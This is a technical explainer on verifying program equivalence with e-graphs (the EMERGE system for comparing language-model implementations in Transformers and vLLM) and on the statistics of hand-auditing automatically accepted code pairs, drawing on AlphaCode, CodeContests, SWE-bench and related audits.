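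RL4RLA simplifies two programs with fixed rules and runs them only if the simplified forms match. EMERGE instead starts by running both versions on the same input and looking for intermediate results with nearly equal values. It then needs a rewrite rule to justify treating each pair as equal. If it has no suitable rule, it constructs one and checks it. Zhan and colleagues chose this approach because writing rules by hand for every difference between two libraries is impractical.

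### E-graphs and congruence

EMERGE records its matches in an e-graph, or equality graph, which groups expressions into classes and treats all the expressions in a class as equal. Researchers developed e-graphs in the late 1970s for automated theorem provers, according to *egg* (2020), which introduced the e-graph library that EMERGE uses.

*Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (Nandi, Willsey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the expression a + a. Applying the rule x + x = x × 2 adds a × 2 to the same class and keeps a + a. Ordinary simplification would replace one form with the other and might discard the one a later rule needs.

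The operations in an e-graph take classes as inputs, which saves a lot of space. If a product has ten factors and each factor has two equal forms, the e-graph stores 20 forms but represents 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the product.

It also makes it easy to apply congruence, the rule that the same operation gives equal outputs for equal inputs (if a = b, then f(a) = f(b)). When two classes merge, the software looks for operations that now have the same inputs and merges their results too, repeating this until nothing changes. EMERGE puts both versions of a model into one e-graph and declares them equivalent if their outputs end up in the same class.

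### From matching values to a rule

Zhan and colleagues illustrate the method with part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A tool called TorchDynamo first records each version's operations as a graph.

EMERGE then matches the inputs and weights. The two libraries store one of the weight matrices in different layouts, so the numbers do not match directly. It tries transposing, reshaping, splitting and joining arrays until it finds that one matrix is the transpose of the other. The next few steps use the same operations in both versions, so congruence merges their results without any new rule.

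The versions then diverge. Transformers uses an operation called addmm, and vLLM uses one called linear:

addmm(b, a, c) = b + ac

linear(a, w, b) = awᵀ + b.

Their results have matching values, so EMERGE looks for a rule to connect them. It traces both results back to a set of earlier classes that determines them both, here a, b and c, and replaces these classes with variables:

linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c).

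The rule is correct because transposing c twice restores it. In this model, a is the output of a normalization step, but EMERGE leaves that out of the rule, so the rule applies to any a and EMERGE can reuse it in later layers. Because the rule covers much more than the single run that suggested it, EMERGE has to check it before using it.

Once the rule passes, the two results merge and congruence extends the match as far as the attention step. Transformers computes attention with several operations, whereas vLLM uses a single kernel, so EMERGE needs another rule to connect them before the outputs merge.

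### Two ways to accept a rule

If a rule involves only simple arithmetic or rearranges arrays, EMERGE uses the solver Z3 to search for a counterexample. If Z3 proves that none exists, EMERGE labels the rule "formally verified".

Under one such rule, cutting an array into pieces of length 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces. This is true for an array of length 1,536. But with length 1,200, the first method gives pieces of 512, 512 and 176, and the second gives three pieces of 400. EMERGE therefore applies the rule only when the array's length satisfies a condition attached to the rule.

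EMERGE uses random tests for fused kernels and more complicated operations. It first works out which array shapes the rule permits, such as matrix sizes that allow multiplication, then draws values of the right kind. For example, an operation that looks up words in a table needs whole numbers within the table's range. EMERGE rejects any rule whose conditions cannot all hold, because such a rule could never fail a test. It labels a rule that passes "empirically validated".

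Across five pairs of models, EMERGE used 86 rules, or 54 after removing duplicates. It formally verified 64 of the 86 and empirically validated the other 22. The rule for linear and addmm is among those 22 because EMERGE classes linear as too complex for the solver, although one line of algebra proves the rule.

Zhan and colleagues do not report how many random tests a rule must pass or what tolerance those tests use, so readers cannot estimate the chance that a wrong rule passes.

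Results from Ruler, an earlier system by Nandi and colleagues, suggest that this chance depends heavily on the type of data. Ruler also finds rules by matching values and applies them in an e-graph. Nandi and colleagues ran it with 72 combinations of settings, accepting rules on tests alone, then checked the rules with a solver. In 53 cases all the rules were correct, and in one case two of 51 were wrong. In the other 18, Ruler detected a contradiction and stopped.

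Sixteen of those 18 cases involved 32-bit integers, which have rare exceptions that random tests easily miss. For example, the square of 65,536 is 2³², which a 32-bit integer stores as 0. Only about one integer in 65,536 has a square stored as 0, so 1,000 random tests would miss this behaviour 98.5% of the time. Only one of the 24 combinations for fractions ended in a contradiction.

### How one wrong rule spreads

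EMERGE treats all accepted rules alike, whether they were tested or proved. Suppose one attention kernel uses all the earlier words in a text and another uses only the last 4,096. If all the random tests use shorter texts, the kernels agree on every test, and EMERGE accepts a rule that treats them as equal. In a model with 32 layers, this one rule can cause 32 wrong merges. Congruence then merges the matching computations that use these kernels, including the final outputs.

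The values stored in the e-graph will not necessarily reveal the mistake. After each merge, EMERGE keeps one of the two values and re-runs the operations that depend on it. This prevents harmless rounding differences from building up over many layers, but it can also erase the effects of a real error. Suppose a wrong rule merges the results 5.00 and 5.04, which are within the default tolerance, and the next operation subtracts 4.9:

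| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the subtraction | 5.00 | 5.04 |
| After it, in the original programs | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| After it, in the merged e-graph | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A comparison of the original programs would find the last difference too large. In the e-graph, the difference has disappeared.

Ruler partly guards against this by storing each class's values on a fixed set of test inputs and stopping if a merge would join classes with conflicting values. Nandi and colleagues found that the consequences of a wrong rule tend to multiply until they produce an obvious contradiction, such as two different constants being equal. Zhan and colleagues describe no such check in EMERGE. Running both complete models on new inputs and comparing their outputs would be a partial substitute, because no merge would have replaced any of the values.

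When EMERGE merges the outputs, it shows only that the recorded computations are equivalent, provided all the rules it used are correct. Zhan and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that merging confirms "full functional equivalence" for every correct pair they tried. vLLM's attention kernel is too opaque for the solver, so the result for each model probably depends on at least one rule checked only by testing.

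The 22 tested rules average about four per model. If each rule had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a model's result would depend on at least one wrong rule about 4% of the time. At 5% per rule, this rises to about 19%.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a tested rule could be wrong and lead to a false positive, but report none in their benchmark. This is only weak evidence that the rules are correct, because the benchmark consists of pairs believed to be equivalent, and a wrong rule applied to an equivalent pair still gives the right overall answer. Faulty pairs are a better test because a wrong rule could make them appear equivalent.

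Smaller rules are easier to prove or correct individually, but a larger rule can save work. Zhan and colleagues compared EMERGE's rules for models split across several GPUs with those that Wang, Ding and colleagues wrote by hand for a system called Entangle. EMERGE found a single rule that equates a whole feed-forward block, a standard part of a language model, with the sum of two halves computed separately. Entangle derives the same equivalence by combining smaller rules, such as one for splitting a matrix multiplication.

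### Thirteen known bugs

Zhan and colleagues tested EMERGE on 13 bugs that developers had already fixed in Transformers or vLLM. EMERGE detected ten of them, identifying the exact faulty operation in six cases and the right part of the model in three. In the remaining case, it pointed to a later step.

For comparison, they ran TTrace, which compares intermediate results with those of a trusted program. It detected seven of the 13 bugs and never identified the exact operation. Jiang, Fu and colleagues introduced the system in *TTrace* (2025), and it has since appeared under the name nnTrace, according to the reference list of *Plumbline* (2026).

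EMERGE found all seven of these bugs and three more. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally likely to find each of the three bugs that only one of them found, one or the other would find all three 25% of the time.

The comparison also uses TTrace outside its intended setting. Jiang and colleagues designed it to check training programs that run on many GPUs against a version that runs on one. TTrace assumes that corresponding parts of the two programs have the same names, but names often differ between libraries. In its intended setting, it detected 11 known bugs and three new ones.

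EMERGE reports a mismatch whenever it fails to connect the outputs, whether because of a bug or a missing rule. As with LARK's planted errors, the detections are evidence of bugs only because EMERGE also accepts correct models. In six cases it also gave the exact location, which is further evidence that it found real faults. However, Zhan and colleagues do not report running EMERGE on the repaired version of each program, which would show whether the bug caused the mismatch.

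### Eight new issues

EMERGE also found eight new issues. Developers confirmed all of them and had fixed two by the time of publication. Three involve the same neglected setting in different models or libraries, so there are six distinct kinds of mistake.

That setting controls whether GPT-2 divides its attention scores by a fixed number, typically 8, before turning them into weights. Scores of 8 and 0 give weights of about 0.9997 and 0.0003 without the division, and 0.73 and 0.27 with it. According to the repair notes in SemanticDiff's *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention*, Transformers still divided the scores with either of two fast attention methods when a user had turned the division off.

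Hugging Face lists the division as on by default, and the faulty program works correctly with that setting. Zhan and colleagues found the fault because they also ran models with other settings.

### Branches that no input reached

EMERGE's algorithm returns either "equivalent" or a failure, so the three bugs it missed are presumably false positives. Three out of 13 is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 54%.

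Two of the three bugs were in branches that the test inputs never triggered. One affected how a Mistral model handles long prompts. The other affected LongRoPE, a method that lets Phi models read longer texts by changing the rotation angles that encode word positions. LongRoPE uses separate lists of scaling factors for short and long texts, and doubling a factor halves the corresponding angle.

Suppose a program switches to the second list when a text exceeds 4,096 words, and that list contains an error. If every test prompt is shorter, the recorded graph will not include that list. EMERGE could prove every rule it uses and still accept the faulty program, because the algebra covers only the operations that ran. Ordinary tests on the same prompts would also miss the error, so requiring both checks to pass would not help.

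vLLM's current *phi3_long_rope_scaled_rope* code chooses the list when it loads the model, based on the maximum text length in the settings. Switching lists partway through a text would invalidate stored results, according to a code comment. A tester has to change the settings as well as the prompts to cover both lists in this version.

Zhan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Suppose each word goes to 8 of 64 experts, chosen at random. The chance that a given expert receives no words is then about 26% in a ten-word test and about 0.1% in a 50-word test. Real models do not choose experts at random, so reaching a rarely used expert could take far more words. A tester can record which experts and branches have run and add inputs until all of them have.

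The third missed bug affected how vLLM loads weights from GGUF files, a common model storage format, when it spreads a model across several GPUs. EMERGE does not record the part of the program that contains the bug, so better prompts would not have exposed it.

### A tolerance of 10⁻²

By default, EMERGE treats two values as a possible match if they agree to within an absolute or relative tolerance of 10⁻². KernelBench originally used the same tolerance to decide whether a kernel was correct, which let many errors through. The tolerance is usually less risky in EMERGE, because a rewrite rule must still confirm a possible match between intermediate results.

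Weights are an exception, because EMERGE can merge two weight arrays without a rule as soon as their values match. Hugging Face's default settings for GPT-2 give new weights a standard deviation of 0.02. If the weights are normally distributed, about 38% are smaller than 0.01 in size, so a program that replaced all of these with zero could pass the matching test. Transposing or splitting an array does not change its numbers, so a tester can require an exact match if both versions store weights in the same number format.

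Comparisons of computed results need some tolerance. The tests that accompany the GPT-2 repair allow differences of 10⁻⁴ for one fast attention method and 10⁻² for the other. Jiang and colleagues argue against using one fixed threshold throughout a model, because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer and different parts may use different number formats. TTrace instead runs the trusted program twice, changing the inputs the second time by about the size of a rounding error. It sets a threshold for each intermediate result according to how much that result changed.

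### Time and scale

On a single GPU, EMERGE took 11 seconds to match two versions of a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. Doubling the number of intermediate results in a graph can quadruple the number of possible matches. EMERGE limits this growth partly by comparing only results that depend on the same inputs. When Zhan and colleagues turned off any one of their main optimizations, the full benchmark took more than an hour.

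EMERGE has not been tested on models with around 200 billion parameters. The experiments also cover only language models in Transformers and vLLM, so they do not show how well the method works with other libraries.

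## Checking accepted pairs by hand: what a clean sample proves

Every automated check can accept a wrong pair, so researchers often read some of the accepted pairs themselves. If they find no errors, how much this proves depends mostly on how many pairs they read. A clean sample of 10 is compatible with a quarter of all accepted pairs being wrong, whereas a clean sample of 300 limits the error rate to about 1%.

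### AlphaCode's fifty programs

An early audit of this kind concerned AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs for competition problems. Software accepted a program if it passed every test for its problem, so a false positive here is a wrong program that passed. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, took 50 random problems that one of their models had solved and read one accepted program for each. They did this for their own dataset, CodeContests, with and without their improvements to its tests, and for two older datasets. They report the percentages, from which the counts and intervals follow:

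| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong, out of 50 | 95% interval | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 30 (60%) | 45–74% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 15 (30%) | 18–45% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 31 (62%) | 47–75% | 88% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 204 | 2 (4%) | 0.5–14% | 46% |

The true error rate behind the 4% in the last row could easily be 1% or 10%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. A sample of 50 would have a 2.5% chance of containing two or more errors if the true rate were 0.5%, and the same chance of containing two or fewer if it were 13.7%.

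The improvement is still clear, because the whole interval lies below the other three. The percentages also understate it. The model could draw a million programs for each CodeContests problem but only 200 for each HumanEval problem, so wrong programs had far more chances to pass by luck on CodeContests.

To improve the tests, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs at random, for example by increasing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it, and they dropped problems that still had too few tests.

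The last column shows how much the false-positive rate depends on the definition of a match. Of the 50 programs the improved tests accepted, 21 gave correct answers but were too slow for the competition's limits. They are functionally equivalent to a good solution, but they are failures if the question is whether AlphaCode found an efficient algorithm. Counting them too gives a false-positive rate of 46%, with an interval of 32% to 61%.

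### What later audits found

Reading accepted programs cannot reveal correct programs that the tests reject, and the CodeContests tests rejected many. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran those tests on 1.72 million programs by human contestants, already labelled right or wrong. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. One cause was invalid inputs, such as a graph with a cycle when the problem rules out cycles. Only 67% of the 1.18 million generated inputs met the constraints of their problems. Another cause was that the tests allowed only one right answer, although many problems have several.

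These results do not contradict AlphaCode's 4%, which was measured on accepted programs in a small validation set. The later study covers correct and incorrect programs across the whole dataset, most of which is training data.

A second figure seems harder to reconcile. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, found that CodeContests' tests reject only 76–78% of wrong programs, even after removing the invalid inputs. So the tests accept almost a quarter of wrong programs, yet only 4% of AlphaCode's accepted programs were wrong. Both can be true, because the two percentages have different denominators. If a share w of all submitted programs is wrong, and the tests accept 23.7% of wrong programs and 99% of correct ones (the study's rates for ordinary problems), the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

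0.237w / (0.237w + 0.99(1 − w)).

| Share of submitted programs that are wrong | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 96% |

The same tests can therefore be adequate for checking a strong programmer's work but nearly useless for filtering the output of a search that is usually wrong. A false-positive rate from one search system does not apply to another.

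Stricter tests can also reject more correct programs. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise the tests repeatedly, using mistakes on known programs as feedback. On 11 million programs, the new tests rejected about 91% of the wrong ones and about 11% of the correct ones.

Audits of other benchmarks have found false positives too. In SWE-bench Verified, a system tries to repair a reported fault in real software, and the repair is accepted if certain tests pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that 7.8% of accepted repairs failed when they ran all of the developers' tests instead of only the test files changed along with the official repair. They then used a language model to write tests that would distinguish each accepted repair from the official one, and found a difference in behavior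 for 29.6% of them.

A difference is not always an error, since the fault report may not specify the right behaviour. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the differing repairs and judged 22 (28.6%, 95% interval about 19% to 40%) to be certainly wrong. One was meant to stop a geometry program from wrongly reporting imaginary coordinates. It did so by switching off the check in some cases, so the program accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues extrapolate that about 11% of accepted repairs are wrong, not counting any wrong repairs for which the language model found no difference.

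### The limit from a clean sample

Suppose a share p of all accepted pairs is wrong, and a person checks n of them at random. The chance of finding no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the formula for random tests again, with pairs in place of inputs. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small.

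| Pairs checked, no errors | Exact limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the false-positive rate were above 9.5%, a sample of 30 pairs would be completely clean less than 5% of the time. A clean sample doesn't quite mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.5%, because that probability also depends on what one believed before checking. Someone who began by considering every rate equally likely would be 95% sure that the rate is below 9.2%, so the distinction makes little practical difference here.

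Finding an error raises the limit to about 4.7/n for a large sample, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n. To show that the rate is below 5%, a researcher needs 59 clean pairs, or 93 pairs if one of them is wrong.

Shi and colleagues' system generates test inputs meant to break wrong programs. Expert programmers inspected a random sample of 600 inputs and found that all were valid and broke the programs they targeted. If the experts missed nothing, readers can put the limit on the share of bad inputs at 0.5%.

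The limit applies only to pairs that were not used to develop the check. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that its tests accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one in its own collection. If its developers kept adding tests until this was true, the perfect score was guaranteed and does not limit the error rate on new programs.

### Samples from a small set

When the accepted pairs form a short list, checking some of them also reduces the number that could still be wrong. Suppose a search produced 20 accepted pairs and a person checks 10 without finding an error. If three of the 20 are wrong, all three must be among the 10 unchecked pairs, which happens with probability

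(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) = 10.5%.

With four wrong pairs, a further factor of 7/17 reduces this to 4.3%. The 95% limit is therefore three pairs out of 20, or 15%, compared with 25.9% for 10 pairs from a very large set. In general, if D of N pairs are wrong, the chance that n checked pairs are all correct is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n pairs from N. The limit is the largest D for which this is at least 5%.

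The correction applies to AlphaCode's audit because the CodeContests validation set has only 117 problems. If the model had solved all of them, and each problem contributed one program, two errors in a sample of 50 would mean that between 2 and 13 of the 117 programs were wrong (1.7% to 11.1%). If it had solved only 60, the range would be 2 to 5 (3.3% to 8.3%).

These narrower ranges apply only to the programs on the list. Predicting how often the same tests would accept a wrong program on new problems requires the wider interval of 0.5% to 13.7%.

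### "No false positives" without a sample size

Xiong and colleagues report no false positives among the RL4RLA pairs they spot-checked, but not how many they checked. If the reviewer made no mistakes, samples of different sizes would support these conclusions about the accepted linear-system pairs, of which there could be up to 480:

| Assumed sample size | Limit on the false-positive rate | Most wrong pairs possible among 480 |
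|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 123 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 44 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12 |

Each set of runs could contribute up to 20 pairs. With a sample of 30, two whole sets could be wrong, so a stage with a reported success rate of 100% could have a true rate of zero. With a sample of 100, at most 12 pairs could be wrong, which rules out a full set of 20 being wrong.

A clean sample is evidence against a very high rate of false positives, but without the sample size, a reader can't tell how high a rate it rules out. A paper could report "no false positives were found" after checking a single pair, which would limit the rate only to 95%.

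### Errors that the reviewer misses

All these limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If a reviewer notices only a share s of them, each checked pair reveals an error with probability sp, and the chance of a clean sample becomes (1 − sp)ⁿ. The limit is then

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

At s = 80%, every limit rises by a quarter, so the limit for 30 clean pairs is 11.9% instead of 9.5%. At s = 50%, it is 19%, twice the original 9.5%.

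The 80% is an illustration, and the right figure depends on the kind of error. A person could easily overlook the difference between the preconditioners R⁻¹R⁻ᵀ and R⁻ᵀR⁻¹, but would probably notice a missing instruction. The errors that matter most here have already passed the automated checks, so they are likely to be harder to see than average. A reviewer who reads only the simplified forms cannot find an error that the simplification introduced, because the two forms are identical.

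Careful reviewers work through examples as well as reading the code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) inspected 212 code changes by comparing each with the human version and tracing inputs that had triggered the original bug. For the preconditioners, one 2 × 2 example worked by hand would reveal the difference.

The reviewer also has to consider whether the target itself is correct. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports that an earlier study found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of its problems. A program that copies such a defect would match its target but still be wrong.

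Some researchers use a language model as the reviewer, which makes it easier to measure both kinds of mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five models judge whether programs were correct or buggy without running any tests. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more when prompts asked for explanations and fixes. With one prompt, a model accepted none of the buggy programs from two benchmarks, but it also rejected more correct ones. A reviewer like this would rarely miss an error but raise many false alarms, so a person would have to check its objections before counting them.

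### When many pairs contain the same program

Many of RL4RLA's successful runs may have ended in the same program. Suppose a reviewer checks 30 accepted pairs and finds no errors, but the pairs contain only five different programs. If the sample was random, the limit of 9.5% still holds for the share of accepted runs that are wrong. The sample is much weaker evidence of how the check would perform on new programs, because it covers only five, and five clean pairs give a limit of 45%.

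A report should therefore give the number of distinct programs as well as the number of pairs. The canonical forms used for acceptance can't be used to count distinct programs, because all programs accepted for one target have the same form. A weaker canonical form, which only standardizes names and removes unused instructions, would distinguish programs that algebraic simplification had reduced to the same form.

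RL4RLA has about a dozen targets. If all the runs for each target produced the same program, a person could check every distinct pair in an afternoon. Finding no errors would show that every accepted match in those experiments was correct, barring reviewer error. For new targets, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 22% after 12 clean pairs, even if those 12 were a random sample of the targets of interest.

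Programs from a language model can also share a mistake without being identical. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, generated up to 100 programs per task, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and returned one from the largest group if that group was large enough. This reduced the error rate of the returned answers from about 65% to 2%. The few remaining errors came from misinterpretations of the task that gave many programs the same wrong behaviour. Agreement among 100 programs is therefore much weaker evidence than 100 independent checks.

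### Sampling from every target

A faulty simplification rule may affect every program for one target and none for the others. Suppose 400 accepted pairs are spread evenly over 20 targets, and all 20 pairs for one target are wrong. A simple random sample of 20 pairs would include none of the wrong pairs about 35% of the time. A sample with one pair from each target would always include one.

Sampling by type also shows where the errors are. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, asked language models to write programs that simulate electricity grids. Software accepted a program if its final number matched that of a reference program. Engineers then checked cases that passed under two ways of assisting the models. They found that the program had done the requested analysis in 88% of cases with the full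 method, which supplied selected documentation, and 66% with a simpler one, which only asked the model to fix its errors. The same automated check therefore had false-positive rates of 12% and 34%. A single pooled rate would have hidden this difference and made the simpler method look better than it was.

The drawback is that each target gets only a small sample. With five clean pairs, the rate of false matches for any one target could still be as high as 45%. It makes sense to take more pairs from targets that matter more or whose rules have had little testing, and to weight the results by each target's share of accepted pairs.

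### Matches among the rejected pairs

Estimating missed matches requires reading rejected pairs by hand, and a simple random sample of them is often inefficient. Suppose a search submits 10,100 programs, and the check accepts 100, all correctly, and rejects 10,000, of which 50 really match the target. The check has missed a third of all true matches. But only one rejected pair in 200 is a match, so a random sample of 100 would contain none about 61% of the time. Showing that no more than 10 of the 10,000 are matches would take a clean sample of well over 2,000.

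Rejected pairs that nearly passed are a better place to start. Pairs whose outputs agree but whose canonical forms differ are good candidates, because a missing algebraic rule would cause this mismatch. To find them, RL4RLA would have to run the tests on rejected pairs too.

### Planted errors

A tester can use planted errors to measure how often a human reviewer misses a mistake, as well as how often an automated check does. To test the reviewer, the tester can mix pairs that contain a planted error into the real sample without telling them which pairs those are.

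A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could be as low as 56%. At that rate, the limit from 30 clean pairs would be 17%, compared with 11.9% at a rate of 80%. LARK rejected all 42 of its altered kernels, but by the same formula it could still miss up to 6.9% of such errors. That figure is optimistic because the 42 came from only nine kernels.

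Planted errors can also reveal checks that do not work at all. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) re-examined the labels of programs from three benchmarks. For one, MBPP, the released software never ran its tests, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 known to be faulty. Once the tests ran, all 252 failed. For another, QuixBugs, the tests ran, but 35 of 40 faulty programs passed. In both cases, a few programs with known errors would have exposed the problem before anyone used the labels.

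Planted errors are usually simple changes, such as a wrong sign or a missing step. Real errors that survive a search may be subtler, so the detection rate measured on planted errors is probably higher than the rate for real ones. *CodeAssay* uses planted errors to check its test suites, but combines them with independently audited reference solutions and hidden tests.

### Searching for counterexamples with a language model

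A person takes several minutes to read a pair, whereas a language model can search thousands of pairs for an input that separates the two programs. Allamanis and Yin (2025) built ProbeGen for this in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*. The model reads both programs and writes inputs that might make them behave differently. Software runs the programs on these inputs and returns the outputs, which the model uses to choose its next inputs. ProbeGen calls the model at most 21 times per pair. The model doesn't have to predict the right output, because any difference between the two outputs shows that the programs aren't equivalent.

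Allamanis and Yin used ProbeGen to check about 10,000 programs that language models wrote for a Python benchmark. It found a counterexample for 24.3% of the programs that passed the benchmark's tests.

Some counterexamples do not matter. One task was to count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. ProbeGen found that the Greek letters ΣΣ become σς if a program converts the whole text to lower case, but σσ if it converts each letter separately. This difference might be a serious error in software used in Greece but irrelevant in a student exercise. Another language model therefore filters out counterexamples that use invalid inputs or show only unimportant differences. Without the filter, about 43% of the passing programs would count as wrong.

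To check the filter, Allamanis and Yin read a sample of the remaining counterexamples themselves and judged 77.1% of them to be valid. This reduces the estimated share of wrong programs to

24.3% × 77.1% = 18.7%.

Their judgements agreed well but not perfectly (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The 18.7% may also be higher than in normal use, because they had asked the models to write as, for example, a "careless" or "rushed" programmer to get varied mistakes.

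ProbeGen also misses errors. The benchmark's ordinary tests rejected 12.5% of the programs for which ProbeGen found no counterexample, according to the paper's text, or about 15% according to its table. ProbeGen therefore works best on programs that have already passed the ordinary tests.

CodeHacker measures how often such a search finds errors that tests have missed. Shi and colleagues collected programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the competition's official ones. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found a counterexample for 65% of them, and GPT-5-Mini for 51%. DeepSeek's rate fell to 24% with reasoning turned off. If 20% of accepted programs are wrong, and a search that catches 65% of wrong programs finds no counterexample for a given program, the chance that the program is wrong falls to about 8%.

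A search of every pair can establish more than a careful reading of a few. Suppose the search covers all 480 of RL4RLA's possible pairs, detects each wrong pair with probability 65%, and finds none. If three pairs were wrong, it would miss all three only

0.35³ = 4.3%

of the time, so at most two are wrong at the 95% level. Reading 100 of the pairs without error, even with a perfect reviewer, leaves up to 12.

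This calculation assumes that the search misses errors independently. If 20 runs ended in the same wrong program, the search would probably miss all 20 or none. The 65% comes from competition programs, and the rate for linear algebra could be quite different. A tester would have to measure that rate with planted errors.

### One program, one reviewer

Sometimes there is only one accepted program to check. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (May 2026), Gorantala, Tong and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Within 24 hours, the search made one central operation 2.5 times as fast on Google's AI chips, and two others 1.3 and 1.2 times as fast.

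For the first of these operations, the tests encrypt random inputs, run the candidate program, decrypt the results and compare them with the expected values. For the other two, the tests compare the encrypted outputs with those in a hidden test set. A programmer then reviews the best program before adding it to the library. Gorantala and colleagues write that software could in principle check equivalence instead, but call this "currently an unsolved research problem". Volta, RACER and LARK check equivalence for many GPU kernels, but were not built for these chips.

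AlphaEvolve made the largest single saving by no longer converting certain values to 8-bit integers, which left them in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. This format represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but rounds 257 to 256. The change is safe because an earlier step keeps the values between 0 and 255. A reviewer can confirm this for every input by reading that step, whereas random tests cover only the values they happen to produce.

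The sampling formulas aren't useful for a single program, because one clean check only puts an upper bound of 95% on the error rate. The risk depends on how often the tests let a wrong program through and how often the reviewer notices. If 5% of programs that pass the tests are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, about 1% of the programs added to the library will be wrong. If the reviewer catches only half, 2.6% will be wrong.
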